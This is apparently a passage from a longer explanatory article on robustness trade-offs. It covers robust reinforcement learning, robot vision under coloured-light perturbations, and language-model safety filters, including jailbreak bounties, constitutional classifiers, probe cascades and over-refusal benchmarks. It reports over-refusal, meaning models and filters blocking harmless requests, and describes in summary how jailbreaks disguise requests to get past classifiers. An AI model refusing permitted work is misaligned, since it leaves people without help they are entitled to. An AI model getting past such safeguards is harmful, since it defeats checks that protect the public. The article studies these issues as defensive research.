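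*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues that the compromise is often unnecessary. It assumes that a small perturbation never makes an observation look like a state that calls for a different action, so the policy that is best without attacks is also best under attack. As in the result for well-separated image classes, the assumption removes the conflict in advance. It fails if, for example, a tiny change in a camera image can hide whether a traffic light is red. Where the assumption holds, the fragility of trained policies comes from training, and the paper proposes reducing the largest errors in the learned reward estimates.

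A policy can also lose reward because the model of the plant is wrong. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that one of the policies with the highest average reward under the expected model loses at most σH₀ under the worst allowed model. If σH₀ is 0.2 and that policy earns 10 per step under the expected model, it still earns at least 9.8 in the worst case. A designer who can accept that loss doesn't need a robust method. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts with the lowest acceptable value for a policy and computes how inaccurate the model of the sensors can be before the policy falls below it. This limit is similar to a stability margin.

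A policy trained on one exact model can also fail to learn to use feedback that would make it robust. In *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) trained policies to keep water tanks at a chosen level. Each policy also received the running total of past errors, which ordinary controllers use to remove a lasting offset. A policy trained on a single simulated tank could learn the right pump setting for each level and ignore the total, but it then held the water at the wrong level in a different tank. When the training tanks had different properties, memorised settings no longer worked, so the policy had to learn to use the running total.

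### Robots that ignore colour

In recent experiments, robust training sometimes barely reduced success without disturbances. Guo and colleagues trained π₀ against worst-case errors in its movements and whichever kind of altered input was harming it most. In simulation, its success rate without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%, while its average under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. But these disturbances were preset, which makes them an easier test than the strongest attack on each picture. Random noise in the movements also remained a problem. Under Gaussian noise, success rose only from 31.4% to 36.0%.

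Tests can also underestimate how much performance a model loses when it is made more robust. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a coloured spotlight on a robot's workspace in simulation, which reduced the SmolVLA model's success rate from as much as 89.4% to zero. Training on pictures with randomly changed colours, brightness and sharpness seemed to solve the problem. On one set of tasks, the new model succeeded 89.8% of the time in normal light and 93.2% under the spotlight. It also succeeded 90.5% of the time on grey pictures, because it had learned to ignore colour, which the simulated tasks rarely required.

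The loss appeared when a real robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball.

| Training of SmolVLA | Success in normal light | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, with hue kept fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Nine in ten of the second model's failures in normal light came from grasping the wrong ball. Keeping the hue fixed during training removed the trade-off, because the robot no longer learned to ignore hue, which it needed to pick the right ball. The same change helped much less with another model, π₀.₅, which succeeded 51.3% of the time in normal light and 55.0% under the spotlight. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that this model's original training had left it poor at telling colours apart.

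## Do safety filters for language models face the same trade-off?

Companies that run large language models often add a filter that blocks requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The filter is a classifier that labels each request "allow" or "block". Its perturbation set is every way of disguising a harmful request that still gets a useful answer. A disguise that gets past the filter is called a jailbreak. A robust filter blocks harmful requests even when they are disguised. Its nominal cost is the share of harmless requests it blocks, known as over-refusal, plus the computing power it uses. A filter that blocks everything corresponds to the system that does nothing.

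### The threshold curve

A filter scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of disguised harmful requests have the same spread but a higher average. The table shows what two such filters miss at three thresholds.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed (average score 4) | Harmful requests missed (average score 5) |
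|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2.8% |

Changing the threshold moves a filter up or down its column. Better training moves it from the middle column to the right-hand one, where it misses fewer harmful requests at every refusal rate. A new disguise that lowers the scores of harmful requests by 1 moves it back to the middle column.

Each column shows a trade-off curve, but neither has a constant total. In the middle column, the two error rates add up to about 10%, 6% and 18%.

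### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built from a written list of rules. The rules name forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers for each subject, and software then varies their language and wording. Anthropic trained one classifier on these examples to score requests and another to score answers as the protected model writes them. The second classifier cuts off an answer if its score crosses a threshold.

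The first prototype strongly favoured robustness. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten test questions about weapons in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

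For the next version, Sharma and colleagues listed many more allowed subjects, varied the training examples more and chose new thresholds to block as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping refusals of harmless requests below fixed limits. In a version that covered only chemical weapons, the success rate of jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to under 5%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

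The curve itself also shifted, whereas resetting the thresholds would only have moved the filter along it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to all the prototype's subjects, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic instead of 44%. It also let through fewer of the attacks collected during the prototype's test, although the attackers had designed those against the older filter. In separate experiments that held false refusals fixed, classifiers caught more jailbreaks when they were larger or trained on more data.

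### Cheaper filters that miss less

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four filter designs. It counts a jailbreak as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
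|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The older design scores answers without the request, so it can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. An exchange classifier scores both together, which makes it more robust, but it also uses more compute.

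The cascade reduces compute by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier uses about 1/3 as much compute per exchange as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because the larger one makes the final decision.

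The last design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. This takes almost no extra computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. If the older design added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, this one adds less than 1%.

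When the system passes an exchange to the larger classifier, it combines that classifier's score with the probe's. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the example with average scores of 0 and 4, combining two equally good filters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as raising the harmful average to 4.6. At a refusal rate of 0.1%, the share of harmful requests missed falls from 18% to about 6%. With a correlation of 0.9, the share falls only to about 16%.

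The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. If the newest design had the same rate of serious jailbreaks as the older one, testers would have found three or four on average in the 198,000 queries they ran against it, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The tests of the two designs also used different Claude models and partly different questions. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that worked against the two-stage cascade across the test questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

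The fall in refusals is also smaller than a comparison with the 2025 report implies. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported then, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The newest design refuses slightly more than the two before it. It still measured lower than the older design on all three counts, so making a filter more robust doesn't require a matching increase in refusals or computing, although the choice of threshold within each design still involves a trade-off.

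### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to accept more refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the cybersecurity filter has a "safety margin", meaning that it blocks some probably harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. This margin was much larger than for any earlier Claude model. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still got an answer. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, but Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the filters were too broad.

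Later that month, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The classifier blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Other updates reduced refusals. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules in more detail and retraining the classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no attack success rate. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from a looser boundary instead of a better classifier.

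Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet its filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A wider margin should increase false positives, so the classifier had probably improved. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and Anthropic says the filters are equally robust.

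Better classifiers can't remove every conflict. Anthropic lists security tasks that both criminals and legitimate professionals carry out, such as testing whether an intruder could break into a network. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission. If both send exactly the same text, the share of professionals the filter refuses and the share of criminals it lets through add up to 100%, wherever the threshold is. The total is conserved, as in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task.

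More information removes this constraint. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The check acts like advance warning in a control loop, which lets a controller do better than Bode's integral would otherwise permit.

### Over-refusal by the models themselves

A model can also refuse harmless requests without any filter, because it learned in training to avoid certain subjects. Researchers test this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 mostly harmless prompts from ten public test suites. The models scored close to the maximum on the older over-refusal suites, so those suites no longer distinguish well between current models. The study counted blocks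 by the companies' filters separately, so a model can score well on these tests even if its users often encounter refusals.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's underlying model very rarely refused harmless requests on general safety topics, but the filters around it blocked many harmless requests about biology and security.

Models that take spoken input do much worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses audio requests that only seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Adding a text description of the request's background reduced over-refusal on average in every model. Much of the problem was therefore poor use of context, which better training could improve. Several models also had trouble refusing harmful requests without over-refusing, and the balance varied between models.

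Counting refusals also doesn't measure how unhelpful each one is. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer to a response that refuses even safe, related requests. Answers that omit details but offer a useful alternative fall in the middle. During training, the paper's method rewards the model both for answering harmless prompts helpfully and for not refusing them.

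### Paying in ability or in computing power

Training a model to be safer could also make it worse at ordinary tasks. When Ouyang and others at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022, its scores fell on some standard reading and translation tests. Mixing in text like that used in its original training reversed much of the drop. The feedback covered following instructions as well as safety, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from safety training alone.

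A separate filter avoids this problem because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It can still lower the system's overall performance by sending harmless work to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the filters diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the loss due to the filters could be larger or smaller than the 0.8-point gap between 22.8% and 22.0%.

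Jailbreaks also reduce the model's performance for attackers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to disguise their requests more heavily can therefore reduce the harm from a successful jailbreak, though some disguises lower accuracy much less than others.

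Another option is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and others at OpenAI tested this with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made many kinds of attack less successful, with some exceptions, and required no training against those attacks. However, it takes more computing power and time. Sharma and colleagues warn that these demands could be large if a model needs a lot of reasoning to become robust enough, and see filters as a complement to this approach.

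Developers can limit computation by using more of it only on difficult requests. Cunningham and colleagues cite TARS, a system that adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity of the request. Filter cascades work on the same principle. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), earlier experiments found that a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance at detecting misuse, while using little more computation than the probe alone.
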